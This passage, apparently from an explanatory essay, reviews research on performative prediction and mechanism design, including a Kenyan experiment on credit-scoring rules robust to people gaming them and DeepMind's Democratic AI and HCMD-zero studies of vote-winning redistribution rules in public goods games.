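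PR(chosen rule) − PR(best rule) ≤ 2 × (misspecification error + statistical error)

The statistical error comes from having limited data. The misspecification error is the largest gap, over all possible rules, between the true performative risk and the risk the model would predict with unlimited data. The factor of two appears because the model may underestimate the risk of the chosen rule and overestimate the risk of the best rule.

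They illustrate the bound with another coin. The prediction is a number θ between 0 and 1, and the true probability of heads is 0.5 + 0.1θ + 0.3θ². The analyst tries predictions spread evenly over this range, but fits a straight line, 0.5 + bθ. With unlimited data, b is 0.325, and the prediction that minimises the loss under the fitted line is θ = 0.964. The true loss there is 0.117, compared with 0.100 at the best prediction, θ = 1, so using the wrong model increases the loss by 0.017. The misspecification error is 0.075, so the theorem guarantees only that the increase is at most 0.15.

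The alternative is to try rules on real people, without a model, and keep the ones that work. This avoids the error that a wrong model introduces, but it can be extremely slow. With one such method that Lin and Zrnic cite, halving the error of a formula with ten weights takes about 2,000 times as much data. With a model of how people respond, halving the statistical error takes only four times as much. For a neural network with thousands of weights, searching without a model would take far too much data to be practical.

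I don't think the bound justifies trusting a rough model, because the designer usually doesn't know the misspecification error. The gap between the model and people's actual behaviour may be largest under a rule that nobody has tried, as it was for the savings club. Lin and Zrnic's procedure would have helped the club because it starts by trying rules from across the range.

### When an accurate forecast leaves everyone worse off

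The borrowers described so far respond only to the bank. *Performative Prediction on Games and Mechanism Design* (Góis, Mofakhami and colleagues, 2025) studies people who also respond to each other. In its game, a group avoids a disaster if enough members pay to prevent it. Suppose ten people have 1 unit each, cooperating costs 0.2 units, and five cooperators are enough. With fewer than five, there is a 40 per cent chance that everyone loses their unit.

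A forecaster announces who will cooperate, and everyone believes the forecast. Cooperating then makes sense only for someone who expects exactly four others to cooperate. If the forecast names five of the ten people, each of them expects the other four to cooperate and so cooperates too, while the remaining five see that there are already enough cooperators. The forecast comes true, and people earn 0.9 on average. If the forecast names three people, nobody expects exactly four others to cooperate, so nobody cooperates. The retrained forecast then names nobody, which is also accurate, and people earn 0.6 on average.

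If the first forecast names four people as cooperators, the six left out each think that they would be the fifth and cooperate, while the four named do not. The retrained forecast names those six, so everyone concludes that there are already enough cooperators, and no one cooperates. The first forecast can name any number of people from zero to ten, but cooperation lasts only if it names exactly five. Góis and colleagues prove that the probability that retraining ends with no cooperation approaches one as the group grows.

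Both final forecasts are perfectly accurate, so a forecaster who looks only at accuracy has no reason to prefer the one that leaves people better off. In simulations with 20 people on a network, Góis and colleagues trained one neural network to be accurate and another to help groups succeed. The first led to very low cooperation unless groups needed only 20 or 30 per cent of their members to cooperate. The second achieved more cooperation but was less accurate. It could not forecast whatever would help, because the simulated people stopped trusting forecasts that had been wrong.

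The people in the model calculate their advantage exactly, but real players in public goods games often contribute even when they would gain more by not contributing, so real groups may be less fragile than the theorem suggests. Training the second network also required knowing how people make their decisions, which a designer usually doesn't know.

### From scores to sharing rules

The theory also applies if θ is a rule for sharing money. D(θ) then describes what people contribute, and the designer minimises something other than prediction error, such as inequality. The distinction between stable and optimal rules still holds, and it is still difficult to learn how people respond to the rule from records collected under only one rule.

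Retraining is much less useful here. Suppose the designer wants the group to earn as much as possible in the public goods game with a multiplier of 1.6. The group's total is the coins that players keep plus 1.6 times the coins they contribute, so the sharing formula affects it only by changing how much they contribute. With contributions fixed, every formula gives the same total. Every formula is therefore performatively stable, including equal shares, under which people give less and less. The theorem's guarantee doesn't apply because γ is zero.

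A designer of sharing rules therefore needs a model of human behaviour whose predictions change with the rule, and has to retrain that model instead of just refitting the rule. Koster and colleagues' "Repeat" step does this for virtual players. The loop can stop too early, because a model that accurately predicts behaviour under the current rule may still underestimate how well a better, untried rule would work.

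The basic theory assumes that people respond fully before the designer collects new records. Slower responses may only make retraining take longer to settle. If borrowers in the renters example moved halfway to their new default rate each round, retraining from zero would give 0.1, 0.1125, 0.120 and 0.125, and would still end at 0.133. Brown, Hod and Kalemaj proved in 2022 that retraining can converge when behaviour changes gradually, according to Hardt and Mendler-Dünner. But slow responses can also change what is optimal. Tsoy and colleagues find that if a forecaster updates faster than people adapt, exaggeration has no benefit in the current round but can have one in later rounds.

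People's memory of past rules is a more serious problem, because the basic theory leaves it out. No function D(θ) can represent the Haifa parents, who behaved differently before the fine was introduced and after it was removed, although the rule was the same at both times. The designer would have to add people's history to the model, as Góis and colleagues do with trust.

When people react to each other, D(θ) can still describe the group's behaviour, but that behaviour may jump after a small change in the rule, or settle at different levels under the same rule. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues also point out that changing one person's prediction can have a different effect from changing everybody's, so randomising individuals does not measure the effect of changing the rule for everyone. In a four-player public goods game, one player under a new rule would still be playing with three people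 whose incentives had not changed. The designer has to assign whole groups to each rule, so 400 players in groups of four provide only 100 independent observations.

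## A phone app in Kenya that paid people by algorithm

A lender can learn how applicants will game its credit score by paying people to game it and recording what they do. In *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025) tried this with a phone app in Nairobi. They used the measurements to design new scoring rules, then tested them on people. The *American Economic Review* published the study in 2026.

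Many Kenyans borrow through apps that record how they use their phones. An algorithm turns these records into a credit score. At the time of the experiment, about 27 per cent of Kenyan adults had such a loan outstanding. Björkegren and colleagues cite a press report about a fraudster who used 30 SIM cards to study one lender's decisions for several months, then took $30,000 in a day and vanished.

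Lenders usually keep their formula secret and refit it from time to time. Secrecy is hard to reconcile with laws such as the European Union's data protection regulation, which entitles people to meaningful information about how automated decisions work. Secrecy also fails without warning if someone works out the formula.

Financial regulations prevented the researchers from making loans, so their app paid people based on what it guessed about them. For example, it might tell a participant that they could earn up to 1,000 shillings (about $10) if it guessed that they were a high earner. The researchers used incomes from a survey to define a correct payment for each person, which rose with income and reached 1,000 shillings at the 90th percentile. They then measured how far the app's payments were from the correct ones.

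### The cost of changing a habit

Let x be a person's natural behaviour, such as the number of texts they send in a week when nothing depends on it. The rule pays α + βx*, where x* is the number they send once the rule is in force. Changing a habit takes effort, which the model values at

½ × c × (x* − x)²

The first extra text costs almost nothing, and each further one costs more than the last. One more text earns β and costs c(x* − x), so the person stops when the two are equal, at

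x* = x + β/c

With several behaviours, x and β become lists and c becomes a table of costs, C, so the response is x* = x + C⁻¹β. The diagonal entries of C are the costs of changing each behaviour, and the other entries show whether changing one behaviour makes another easier to change. *Performative Prediction* used the same response for its simulated borrowers, but with an invented cost that was the same for everyone.

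If y is the correct payment, a standard regression chooses α and β to minimise the average of

(y − α − βx)²

The robust method minimises the error after people have responded:

(y − α − β(x + C⁻¹β))²

β appears twice here because each weight is also an incentive. If the cost model is right, the resulting rule is performatively optimal, whereas repeated retraining can at best find a stable rule.

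Computer scientists call the general problem strategic classification, after a 2016 paper by Moritz Hardt, Nimrod Megiddo, Christos Papadimitriou and Mary Wootters. A designer announces a rule for sorting people, people change their features at some cost, and the rule sorts them by the changed features. Hardt and his co-authors showed that finding a nearly optimal rule is NP-hard in general, meaning that no known method can do it quickly for every large problem. They also gave a fast method for certain kinds of cost. When the rule is linear, these include the quadratic costs used in Kenya. As far as Björkegren and colleagues know, nobody before them had measured the costs and tried such a rule on real people.

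### A rule that pays for texts and calls

Suppose the correct payment in dollars is

10 + 3 × texts + 2 × calls

where texts and calls are each +1 for a heavy user and −1 for a light user. The four combinations are equally common, so the correct payments are $5, $9, $11 and $15. Half of the people in each group never change their habits. For the other half, c is 2 for texts and 20 for calls. Texts are therefore the better guide to the correct payment, but they are also ten times cheaper to fake.

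A standard regression on natural behaviour gives the formula above, which has no error until people respond to it. Half of the people then raise their texts by 3/2 = 1.5 and their calls by 2/20 = 0.1. Each of them is overpaid by 3 × 1.5 + 2 × 0.1 = $4.70, and the average squared error across everyone is 11.

| Rule | Base payment | Weight on texts | Weight on calls | Squared error, no response | Squared error after response |
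|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat payment | 10 | 0 | 0 | 13 | 13 |
| Standard | 10 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 11.0 |
| Calls only | 10 | 0 | 2 | 9 | 9.0 |
| Robust | 8.9 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 2.2 | 2.2 |

The robust rule cuts the weight on texts by a third and the weight on calls by only a twentieth. It also lowers the base payment to allow for the gaming that remains. Dropping texts is safer than using the standard rule but much worse than using the robust one, because texts still help predict the correct payment even when some people fake them.

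If everyone could game the rule equally well, the standard weights would still work. Every payment would be $4.70 too high, and the designer could subtract $4.70 from the base, although each person would have wasted $2.35 worth of effort. The weights fail because people differ in how well they can game the rule, and the rule can't distinguish someone who naturally texts a lot from someone who is good at faking it.

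Gaming a rule can make its predictions more accurate if the people who should receive more are also better at gaming it. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026) simulate such a case in the appendix to the journal version. The standard rule's squared error falls from 24.6 to 20.5 once people respond, and the robust rule, which takes this pattern into account, reduces it to 10.4.

### Paying for one behaviour at a time

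In records of ordinary phone use β is always zero, so the researchers could measure C only by creating incentives. They had planned to recruit about 1,200 smartphone owners, according to their AEA RCT Registry entry, but recruited 1,557 because their budget grew. The app recorded over 1,000 features of each person's phone use, including calls, texts, battery level and location.

Each Wednesday the app invited participants to take up a "challenge" for the coming week. They saw its terms only after accepting, so the terms could not affect who accepted that week. In each of the first 19 weeks, about a third of participants were in a control week and received a flat payment. The rest faced a simple rule that tied payment to one behaviour, such as 12 shillings for every incoming call. The researchers assigned both the behaviour and the rate at random. Some rates were negative, so people lost money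 for each call or text.

If people make more calls when the rate paid for calls is higher, the slope of that relationship gives 1/c. The table shows some of the estimated costs. The last column applies the formula β/c to a payment of one US cent, which was worth about one shilling.

| Behaviour | Cost c | Change in a week for 1 cent each |
|---|---|---|
| Text sent | 0.035 | 29 |
| Text received | 0.037 | 27 |
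| Call made | 0.48 | 2.1 |
| Call received | 1.11 | 0.9 |
| Different person who texts you | 6.04 | 0.2 |
| Second of average call length | 3.1 million | almost 0 |

Texts are cheap, so people could easily send more of them. Incoming calls were harder to increase than outgoing ones because they depend on other people. Averages and measures of variation were mostly harder to change than simple counts.

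Some of these estimates are rough. A direct regression found that each cent paid per text produced 24.5 more texts, with a standard error of 16.1, so that result alone could be due to chance. But the responses to the simple rules, taken together, were far too large for that. Paying for one behaviour sometimes changed another. People paid for missed incoming calls, for example, also sent more texts, perhaps to ask friends to ring them. But about 95 per cent of these cross-effects were statistically indistinguishable from zero, so the researchers set them all to zero when they designed the rules.

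People also differed in gaming ability, and someone at the 90th percentile found it twice as easy to change a behaviour as someone at the 10th. Participants who described their technical skills as advanced found it only 9 per cent easier than the others, so most of this variation remained unexplained. The robust method treats this variation as noise and puts less weight on the behaviours it affects most.

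The researchers also checked the assumption of quadratic costs, which implies that doubling the rate doubles the response. That implication was roughly true, except that people seemed to respond less to losing money than to earning it.

### Hidden and disclosed rules

Over the next eight weeks, from November 2019 to January 2020, participants faced rules that used several behaviours to predict a characteristic such as income, marital status, technical skill or score on Raven's matrices, a test of reasoning with patterns. None of these rules had been in force during the first phase, so all were held-out rules.

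Participants were randomly assigned either a standard rule or a robust one. The standard rules came from LASSO, a type of regression that drops weak predictors. Both kinds used at most three behaviours so that people could read them on a small screen. Whether the rule was hidden or disclosed was also random. When it was hidden, participants knew only what the app was trying to predict, but when it was disclosed, they saw the formula in words and had a calculator with sliders that showed what they would earn.

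For income, the standard rule added 0.63 cents for each call made, took off 0.40 cents for each text sent and added 0.07 cents for each text received. The robust rule added 0.54 cents for each call made but took off only 0.11 cents for each text sent. Instead of texts received, it used the number of texts sent or received in the evening, which is a little harder to change, and took off 0.12 cents for each.

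People who did not know the rule mostly guessed wrong. Across all the hidden rules, 61 per cent of the estimated changes in behaviour lowered the payment. When the researchers disclosed the rule, 75 per cent raised the payment, although most of the individual changes were too small to distinguish from chance.

The table shows the typical error in a payment (the root mean squared error), averaged over all targets. The expected errors come from the control weeks and the cost model.

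| | Standard rule | Robust rule |
|---|---|---|
| Expected, if nobody responds | $3.66 | $3.74 |
| Actual, rule hidden | $3.78 | $3.71 |
| Expected, rule disclosed | $7.78 | $4.02 |
| Actual, rule disclosed | $4.64 | $4.13 |

Disclosure raised the standard rule's error by 23 per cent and the robust rule's by 11 per cent. Björkegren and colleagues report an increase of 9.3 per cent for the robust rule because they compare its error when disclosed with the standard rule's error when hidden. Theirs is the right figure for a lender that now uses a secret standard formula and is considering publishing a robust one.

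Across 2,544 person-weeks in which the rules were disclosed, the robust rules had an error 51 cents lower than the standard rules, a difference that would arise by chance about 2 per cent of the time. For income alone, the difference was 19 cents over only 164 person-weeks, which could easily be chance. The overall gap was slightly larger, at 57 cents, among people whom the researchers had never paid for the behaviours in the rule, so the method did not depend on having measured the same people beforehand.

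The size of the gap may not be typical. The researchers chose the targets partly because the standard and robust rules for them differed, which was not in their original plan. They acknowledge that this favours targets whose standard rules are easy to game. On the other hand, the robust rules they tested contained small mistakes, because they had not found the best-fitting costs and used a wrong formula for gaming ability until the last week. According to their final model, the typical robust rule in the test achieved 90 per cent of the improvement the corrected rule would have.

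The rules for income and intelligence were not very accurate to begin with. Phone use explained less than 3 per cent of the variation in either, so paying everyone the same amount would have increased the error by only about 1 per cent. Björkegren and colleagues attribute this to observing a small sample of fairly similar people for a short time. For income and intelligence, the experiment is better evidence about limiting the harm from gaming than about the usefulness of phone records.

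### Why rough measurements were enough

The cost model predicted that disclosure would more than double the standard rules' error, to $7.78, but the actual error was $4.64. A regulator who relied on the model would have greatly overestimated the harm from publishing an existing standard formula. For the robust rules, the predicted error of $4.02 was close to the actual $4.13.

The model was too pessimistic about rules that put a lot of weight on easily faked behaviour, so the search avoided them. This mistake was fairly harmless because those rules really were worse, though by less than the model predicted. Optimistic errors are more harmful because a search tends to pick the rules that the model overrates. Björkegren and colleagues suggest that designers may not need to know precisely how hard each behaviour is to fake if the model steers them away from the rules that are easiest to game.

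A designer who can't run an experiment to measure the costs of changing behaviour may still get much of the benefit from a sensible guess. The researchers asked 171 people, mostly American online workers, to guess how Kenyans would respond to the payments. The guesses had a correlation of only 0.30 with the measured costs. Yet in simulations of the disclosed income rule, using guessed costs reduced the error from $3.88 to $3.64, compared with $3.59 for measured costs and $3.60 for excluding the more easily changed half of the behaviours. For the intelligence rule, all these methods were within about two cents of one another. The simulations use the same cost model that exaggerated the standard rules' error, so the real gains were probably smaller.

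Allowing for differences between people mattered more. When the researchers removed the unexplained variation in people's ability to game the rules, the model ranked the disclosed rules by accuracy no better than a model in which nobody responds to the rules.

The test also stayed close to what the researchers had measured. The simple rules paid up to 3 shillings for each evening text, whereas the income rule changed that payment by about a tenth of a shilling. The savings club went wrong because it chose a bonus four times as large as any it had tried. In Kenya, the combination of behaviours was new. If the cross-effects are small, the response to a three-part linear rule is the sum of the three separate responses, so the researchers could predict it without testing every combination.

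This shortcut depends on the rule being linear, which makes one more call worth the same to everybody. If a lender approves everyone above a cut-off, one more call is worth a great deal to someone just below it and nothing to someone far above it. With a neural network, the value of one more call can depend on everything else the person does. The designer would then need to predict a different response for each person, and people might struggle to work out what the rule rewards even if the lender published it.

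### One person, one week at a time

Average payments under the disclosed rules were between $3 and $4 a week, not far below the typical Kenyan digital loan of $4.80 at the time. But each challenge lasted less than a week, whereas the fraudster with the 30 SIM cards had months to prepare, and an ordinary borrower who wants a higher credit limit can learn over several loans. The experiment was designed to limit this sort of learning, so participants never faced a hidden rule for a target after they had seen the formula for it.

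The model treats natural behaviour as fixed, so it can't represent a change in norms. As the payment approaches zero, the predicted response β/c does too. In Haifa, the fine's effect hardly depended on its size and continued after it was removed. Few people have strong moral feelings about how many texts they send, so a similar effect seems less likely here. Björkegren and colleagues could have looked for one in their data, since many participants had unpaid weeks after paid ones. Instead, they used the average of each person's unpaid weeks as that person's natural behaviour, which assumes that the payments had no lasting effect.

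The method also treats every response to a rule as faking. In an earlier version of the paper, *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020), the researchers point out that a rule can encourage a useful change, as when an exam makes students study. Sending more texts didn't make anyone richer, but a borrower who pays off a debt to improve a credit score may become a safer customer. A designer who discouraged that response would lose a benefit that the Kenyan model doesn't count.

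Finally, each participant faced their own randomly assigned rule, and most of the people they called were presumably not in the study. If a lender scored everyone in Nairobi by the same formula, friends could agree to ring each other. Incoming calls were more than twice as hard to increase as outgoing calls in the experiment, but they might then become just as easy to fake. One of the survey's online workers had a similar idea, to ring a friend and leave the line open all day.

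## Democratic AI and the redistribution rule that won votes

The Kenyan rules were linear and each participant faced one alone, which made the responses easier to predict. Responses were harder to predict in *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI* (Koster, Balaguer and colleagues, 2022), where the rule was a neural network that divided money among four people, and what each person received depended on what the other three did. The researchers searched for the rule using virtual players, then had real people vote on it.

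### Four players and three standard rules

The game is the public goods game with four players and a multiplier of 1.6, except that players can have unequal incomes. One player receives 10 coins every round. The other three all receive the same amount, which is 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10 coins each and stays fixed throughout the game.

Koster and colleagues compared three standard ways to share the fund. Equal sharing gives everyone a quarter of it. Proportional sharing returns 1.6 coins for each coin a player put in. Relative sharing divides the fund according to the fraction of their income that players gave, so someone who gives 4 coins out of 4 receives twice as much as someone who gives 5 out of 10. (Their names for the three are "strict egalitarian", "libertarian" and "liberal egalitarian".)

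Suppose the rich player gives 5 coins out of 10 and the three poorer players each give all 4 of theirs. The 17 coins in the fund become 27.2.

| Rule | Rich player receives | Each poorer player receives | Rich player ends with | Each poorer player ends with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 6.8 | 6.8 | 11.8 | 6.8 |
| Proportional | 8.0 | 6.4 | 13.0 | 6.4 |
| Relative | 3.9 | 7.8 | 8.9 | 7.8 |

In an experiment with 756 people, contributions fell over ten rounds of equal sharing and rose under proportional sharing. Under relative sharing, the poorer players quickly learned to give, but the rich player's contributions stayed flat and were lower when the others were poorer. Self-interest could explain this. If everyone gives everything under relative sharing, all four players receive 0.4 × (10 + 3e) coins, where e is a poorer player's income. With e = 4, that is 8.8 coins, so the rich player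 would do better to keep all 10. The rich player gains from full cooperation only if e is above 5.

Equal sharing always came first in this experiment, so the order of the rules may explain some of the differences. The pattern was nearly the same in a later experiment that varied the order.

A designer who wants votes therefore needs the support of the poorer players, who have three of the four votes. But the rich player may have most of the money, and will stop contributing if the rule takes too much of it.

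### A network that imitates players

Each virtual player was a recurrent neural network, which kept a summary of earlier rounds in memory. After every round, the network received 16 numbers giving each player's income, contribution, contribution as a fraction of income, and payment from the fund. It then assigned a probability to each contribution its player could make next, from 0 to 10 coins. Koster and colleagues trained it to give high probabilities to the contributions people had actually made.

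The 16 numbers do not include the rule itself, so the network can respond to a rule only through the payments it produces. The same was true of the human players, because nobody explained the rules to them. A designer can therefore run virtual players under any rule, even an untried one. How closely they match real people depends on whether the training games contained similar payments. If nobody in those games gave 4 coins out of 10 and got nothing back, the network's prediction of what such a person would do next is a guess.

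The virtual players also needed to vote. In pilot sessions, the best predictor of a person's vote was how much they had received from the fund relative to their income. Let r be a player's payments divided by their income and added up over the ten rounds. The probability of voting for rule A over rule B is then

1 / (1 + exp(−1.4 × (r_A − r_B)))

A player who receives one extra round's income over the whole game under rule A votes for it about 80 per cent of the time. One extra coin is half a round's income for a player with an income of 2 but a tenth for a player with 10, so poorer players' votes take fewer coins to win. Using the same formula for every rule assumes that living under a rule doesn't change what people want from it.

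### Ten million simulated games

The rule designer was another neural network. It took the players' incomes and their contributions in the current round, and output each player's share of the fund. Koster and colleagues gave it no memory, partly to keep the rule easy to describe. It therefore couldn't reduce a player's share as punishment for an earlier round.

The researchers trained the designer to win elections against relative sharing, which had beaten many other mixtures of the standard rules in a tournament with virtual players. At each step the virtual players played 512 ten-round games under each of the two rules and voted. The computer then adjusted the designer's weights in the direction that would win more votes. After 10,000 steps the virtual players had played about ten million games, compared with the 4,809 games in the training data that people had played.

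The resulting rule resembles relative sharing, except that it returns almost nothing to players who give less than about half their income.

Koster and colleagues acknowledge that the payments produced during this search "may lie outside of the human data", so the virtual players had to generalise.

Repeatedly collecting new data made this easier. By the end, the virtual players were trained partly on data from people who had played under earlier versions of the AI rule, so the final version was probably much closer to the training rules than a comparison with the three standard rules would suggest.

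They also chose the network's size and settings by its accuracy on 288 further games, which they made as similar as they could to the planned final test. This makes sense if the goal is a good rule, because it tunes the human model to the situations that matter most. These games also tested the network on some combinations of incomes that were missing from the training games. But they are a weak test of whether virtual players can predict behaviour under an unfamiliar rule. To test that, the designer would have to hold out the AI rule and any rules like it.

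Votes for the first AI rule, designed before any person had played under one, would be the most useful evidence on that question. One earlier version did compete against proportional and relative sharing, but from that study Koster and colleagues published only the contributions under the standard rules. The final rule's success is therefore evidence that the whole loop works, but it can't show that a designer could have gone from the old rules to the new one in a single step.

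### What people voted for

In the main experiment, 2,508 people played in groups of four. Each group had ten practice rounds with equal sharing, then ten under the AI rule and ten under one of the standard rules, in either order. Everyone then voted for the rule they wanted in four more paid rounds. The AI rule won 66.2 per cent of the votes against equal sharing, 60.8 per cent against proportional sharing and 54.5 per cent against relative sharing. (The separate counts for each income level, which Koster and colleagues gave in their preprint, add up to 53.8 per cent in the last case.)

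The preprint also gives the virtual players' votes. Each cell of this table shows the AI rule's percentage of the vote, first among virtual players and then among people.

| Income of each poorer player | Against equal sharing | Against proportional sharing | Against relative sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 61 / 57 | 61 / 62 | 51 / 44 |
| 4 | 62 / 70 | 55 / 67 | 51 / 52 |
| 6 | 64 / 63 | 53 / 58 | 52 / 58 |
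| 8 | 64 / 69 | 52 / 58 | 52 / 51 |
| 10 | 68 / 71 | 52 / 60 | 52 / 65 |

The virtual players preferred the AI rule in all 15 comparisons, and people preferred it in 14. The exception was the comparison with relative sharing in the most unequal groups, where the AI rule won 44 per cent of the vote. Koster and colleagues combine these groups with those in which the poorer players had 4 coins, and report 47.4 per cent for the two together, which is statistically indistinguishable from a tie.

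The virtual players were much worse at predicting the size of a win. Against relative sharing, they gave the AI rule 51 or 52 per cent of the vote at every income level, while people gave it between 44 and 65 per cent.

On average, the virtual players cast fewer votes for the AI rule than people did, against all three rivals. This is surprising, because a search for the highest-scoring rule tends to choose one whose predicted score is too high. The voting formula may be part of the explanation. Koster and colleagues found that people chose the AI rule over proportional and relative sharing more often than payments and contributions could explain. So the virtual players could have contributed exactly as people did and still cast too few votes for the AI rule.

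To compare the AI rule with human judgement, Koster and colleagues trained 61 former players as referees, who divided the fund by hand and earned £2 for every vote they won. The 244 people who played under both preferred the AI rule by 62.4 per cent to 37.6. The referees took less account than the AI did of what people had contributed, and they gave too little to poorer players who had been generous. They had practised on the same virtual players as the AI, but for only a few games.

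### A designer that assumed self-interest

Imitating people would be unnecessary if a simple model of self-interest led to an equally good rule. Koster and colleagues tested this by training a second designer on "rational" players, who learn to maximise their own earnings, and keeping everything else the same.

A rational player has a generosity g and contributes the fraction 1/(1 + exp(−g)) of their income. After each round, g moves in whichever direction would have raised the player's own earnings if the others had contributed the same amounts. The players know the sharing rule exactly, but they start with different values of g and learn at different speeds. They vote by the same formula as the virtual players, so the two designers differed only in their model of how people contribute.

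When incomes were unequal, the second designer produced a rule that paid mostly the three poorer players. When real people played under it, the rich player soon stopped contributing, which left less for everyone, including the three the rule was meant to please. Of 736 people who tried both rules, 57.2 per cent preferred the one trained on human data.

The preference varied with income, which the overall figure does not show. According to the counts in the preprint by Koster and colleagues, the rule trained on human data won about 65 per cent of the votes when the poorer players had 6 or 8 coins, but only 53 per cent when they had 2 or 4. With equal incomes it won 48 per cent, so a model of self-interest did just as well.

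A selfish person whom the rule neglects should stop giving, so the rich players' decision to stop doesn't show that people are irrational. It is less clear why the simulated rich players didn't stop soon enough to steer the designer away from the rule. They may learn in small steps. Suppose incomes under relative sharing are 10, 4, 4 and 4, and the poorer players give everything. A rich player who gives 9 coins ends with 8.75, and giving the tenth raises this to 8.80. A player who moves only towards small improvements will therefore settle on giving everything, and never discover that giving nothing would have left them with 10. A person can try giving nothing, so a designer trained on such players could learn to rely on a weakness that real people don't have.

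The comparison also gave human data an advantage that has little to do with psychology. The virtual players had learned from people living under earlier AI rules, while nobody updated the rational players after a test. Some of the 57.2 per cent may reflect the value of repeatedly testing rules on people and retraining on the results.

Another study had more success without human data. In *The Good Shepherd*, Balaguer, Köster and colleagues (2022) trained a rule for the same kind of game entirely on simulated players who learned by pursuing their own earnings. Each candidate rule faced new players for ten steps of learning and was scored on the group's earnings over all ten, so a rule that players were slow to learn scored badly. The researchers then tried the finished rule and the standard ones on 236 human groups, which earned more under the trained rule, as the simulated groups had.

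This evidence is weaker than it sounds because so many people dropped out. Random choices replaced theirs and made up 39 per cent of all responses. Balaguer and colleagues removed these from the analysis, but the remaining players had been reacting to them during the game.

The two studies may disagree because the designers had different goals. The group's total earnings rise only when people contribute more, so a designer that maximises the total has a strong reason to keep the richest player contributing. A designer that maximises votes can try to win three people by sacrificing one, and the result then depends heavily on exactly when that person gives up. A crude human model may therefore be good enough for maximising earnings but not for maximising votes. Nobody has tested this directly, since *The Good Shepherd* did not include a rule trained on human data.

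### Ten rounds under each rule

Each rule lasted only ten rounds. Half the groups played under the AI rule first and half played under it second, which is a standard way to stop practice or tiredness from favouring one rule. But it also averages out carry-over, the lasting effect of an earlier rule that kept the Haifa parents arriving late after their fine ended.

Averages can hide a rule's lasting effect. Suppose that people give 6 coins if their first rule is A and 5 if it is B, and that having lived under A makes them give 1 coin more under B afterwards. Groups that start with A give 6 coins under A and then 6 under B. Groups that start with B give 5 under B and then 6 under A. The averages are 6 for A and 5.5 for B, so A's advantage looks like half a coin instead of one, because its lasting benefit is counted in B's average.

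Everyone also played ten rounds of equal sharing, in which contributions usually fall, before they played under the AI rule. Koster and colleagues checked whether this mattered by giving some groups a block of proportional sharing in between. They report that results were almost identical in the conditions they tried and that people still preferred the AI rule, but they give no figures. This is mildly reassuring about the votes, but it doesn't show how the AI rule affects people's behaviour after it ends.

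Koster and colleagues could have used their experiment to answer that question. After the vote, each group played four more rounds under one of its two rules, chosen at random with odds that matched the votes. Some groups therefore returned to the first rule after ten rounds of the second, which allows the same comparison Gneezy and Rustichini made in Haifa. Koster's team left these rounds out of their analysis. The main rounds could help too, because groups had played under different rival rules before the AI rule. If people gave more under the AI rule after ten rounds of proportional sharing than after ten of relative sharing, the difference would be carry-over from the earlier rule. The data are public, in DeepMind's *hcmd dai* package, so someone may be able to check.

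Ten rounds are also too few for people to get good at exploiting a rule. Tacchetti and colleagues warn that nothing guarantees that a rule designed this way will withstand strategic players, and that people who know their choices will become training data may try to influence the next version. In this game, players' incomes are fully restored each round, whereas a shared resource like the one in *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour* can be depleted.

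### Starting from a random rule

Democratic AI depended on choices the researchers made in advance, such as which rival to train against and what decides a vote. *HCMD-zero* (Balaguer, Köster and colleagues, 2022) removed most of these choices and relied more on the loop.

Balaguer and colleagues began with a random sharing rule. Each group played two games under the same rule, with the same incomes, and voted for the game they preferred. The games differed only in how people happened to play, so the votes showed which outcomes people liked. The researchers fitted one network to the contributions and a separate model to the votes, without assuming that the votes depended on payments relative to income. The designer then improved the rule by competing for simulated votes against a copy of itself, and new groups played under the improved rule. Seven rounds involved 1,656 people and cost about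 $40,000.

In a final test with new players, the resulting rule won 54.3 per cent of the votes against relative sharing. That is about the same as Democratic AI's share, but it came from fewer votes, and chance alone would produce such a result nearly 6 per cent of the time. The method used 1,242 human games, about a quarter as many as Democratic AI, and arrived at a similar rule. When the poorer players had 8 coins and gave 2, a rich player who gave nothing received about 17 per cent of the fund under the fourth version and 6 per cent under the seventh. Two searches with different starting points both produced rules that punish low contributions, which suggests that people in this game like such rules, at least for ten rounds.

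Balaguer and colleagues had to decide how long to search for a better rule before collecting new data. A longer search makes more progress in each round, but it takes the rule further from the games on which the human model was trained. They allowed 2,000 adjustments in each of the earlier rounds and 10,000 in the last. Lenders are similarly advised to change a formula gradually, but here the longest search came at the end, when a mistake could be caught only in the final test.

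The researchers stopped retraining the rule when new versions no longer clearly beat old ones in simulation. The simulated votes come from the latest model of human players, so an error in that model could still make them stop too early.

HCMD-zero also includes a rare attempt to measure how much behaviour shifts as the rule changes. Balaguer and colleagues kept the human model from every round and tested each one on the data from every other round. The models did progressively worse on later data. On round 4 contributions, the round 2 model's error was 23.3 per cent higher than the round 4 model's, and the round 3 model's error was 13.8 per cent higher. Balaguer and colleagues conclude that people had changed how they contributed and voted.

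That is plausible, but these figures would probably look similar even if nobody's behaviour had changed. The model from round 4 had the round 4 games in its training data, so it was predicting choices it had already learned from. It was also a larger network, and each later model had more data than the one before. A fairer test would train networks of the same size on the same number of games from each round, and keep some games from every round for testing.

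The method also requires people to live under unfinished rules, including the random one at the start. Balaguer and colleagues accept that this is suitable only where a bad rule does little harm, and suggest starting from simulated data or restricting the rules the designer may try.

### Modelling people's hidden traits

The virtual players in Democratic AI were copies of one network, which could distinguish generous people from selfish ones only by how they had played so far. *Social World Model-Augmented Mechanism Design Policy Learning* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) models such differences explicitly. Its "social world model" infers a hidden trait for each person, such as a skill or a preference, from that person's record. It then uses everyone's traits, the present situation and the rule in force to predict what the group will do next. The designer trains on these predictions. A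 second network learns to estimate the traits from an incomplete record, so that the designer can adjust the rule while people are still acting under it.

This is close to the remedy that economists adopted after Lucas, with the traits in place of deep parameters.

Zhang and colleagues tried the method on problems such as where to build facilities and how to divide workers into teams. With 32 simulated residents and five facilities to place, the designer reached a target score after about 275,000 training steps, compared with 354,000 for a standard method that doesn't model the residents. The final scores were 6.62 and 6.55, a small difference given that each is an average of only three runs. The method's main advantage is therefore that it needs less data, which would be valuable if the data had to come from people.

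A model can predict behaviour well without identifying the stable traits behind it, as one of Zhang and colleagues' checks shows. In the team problem, each worker's trait was the kind of resource they could produce. The model often confused these types because, late in a game, a worker's earlier moves were enough to predict the next one with little information about the trait. When Zhang and colleagues trained the model only on opening positions, which gave almost no clue to a worker's type, it identified the types much better. A designer who looked only at prediction error would have missed the problem, and predictions based on earlier moves may fail once a new rule changes how people move.

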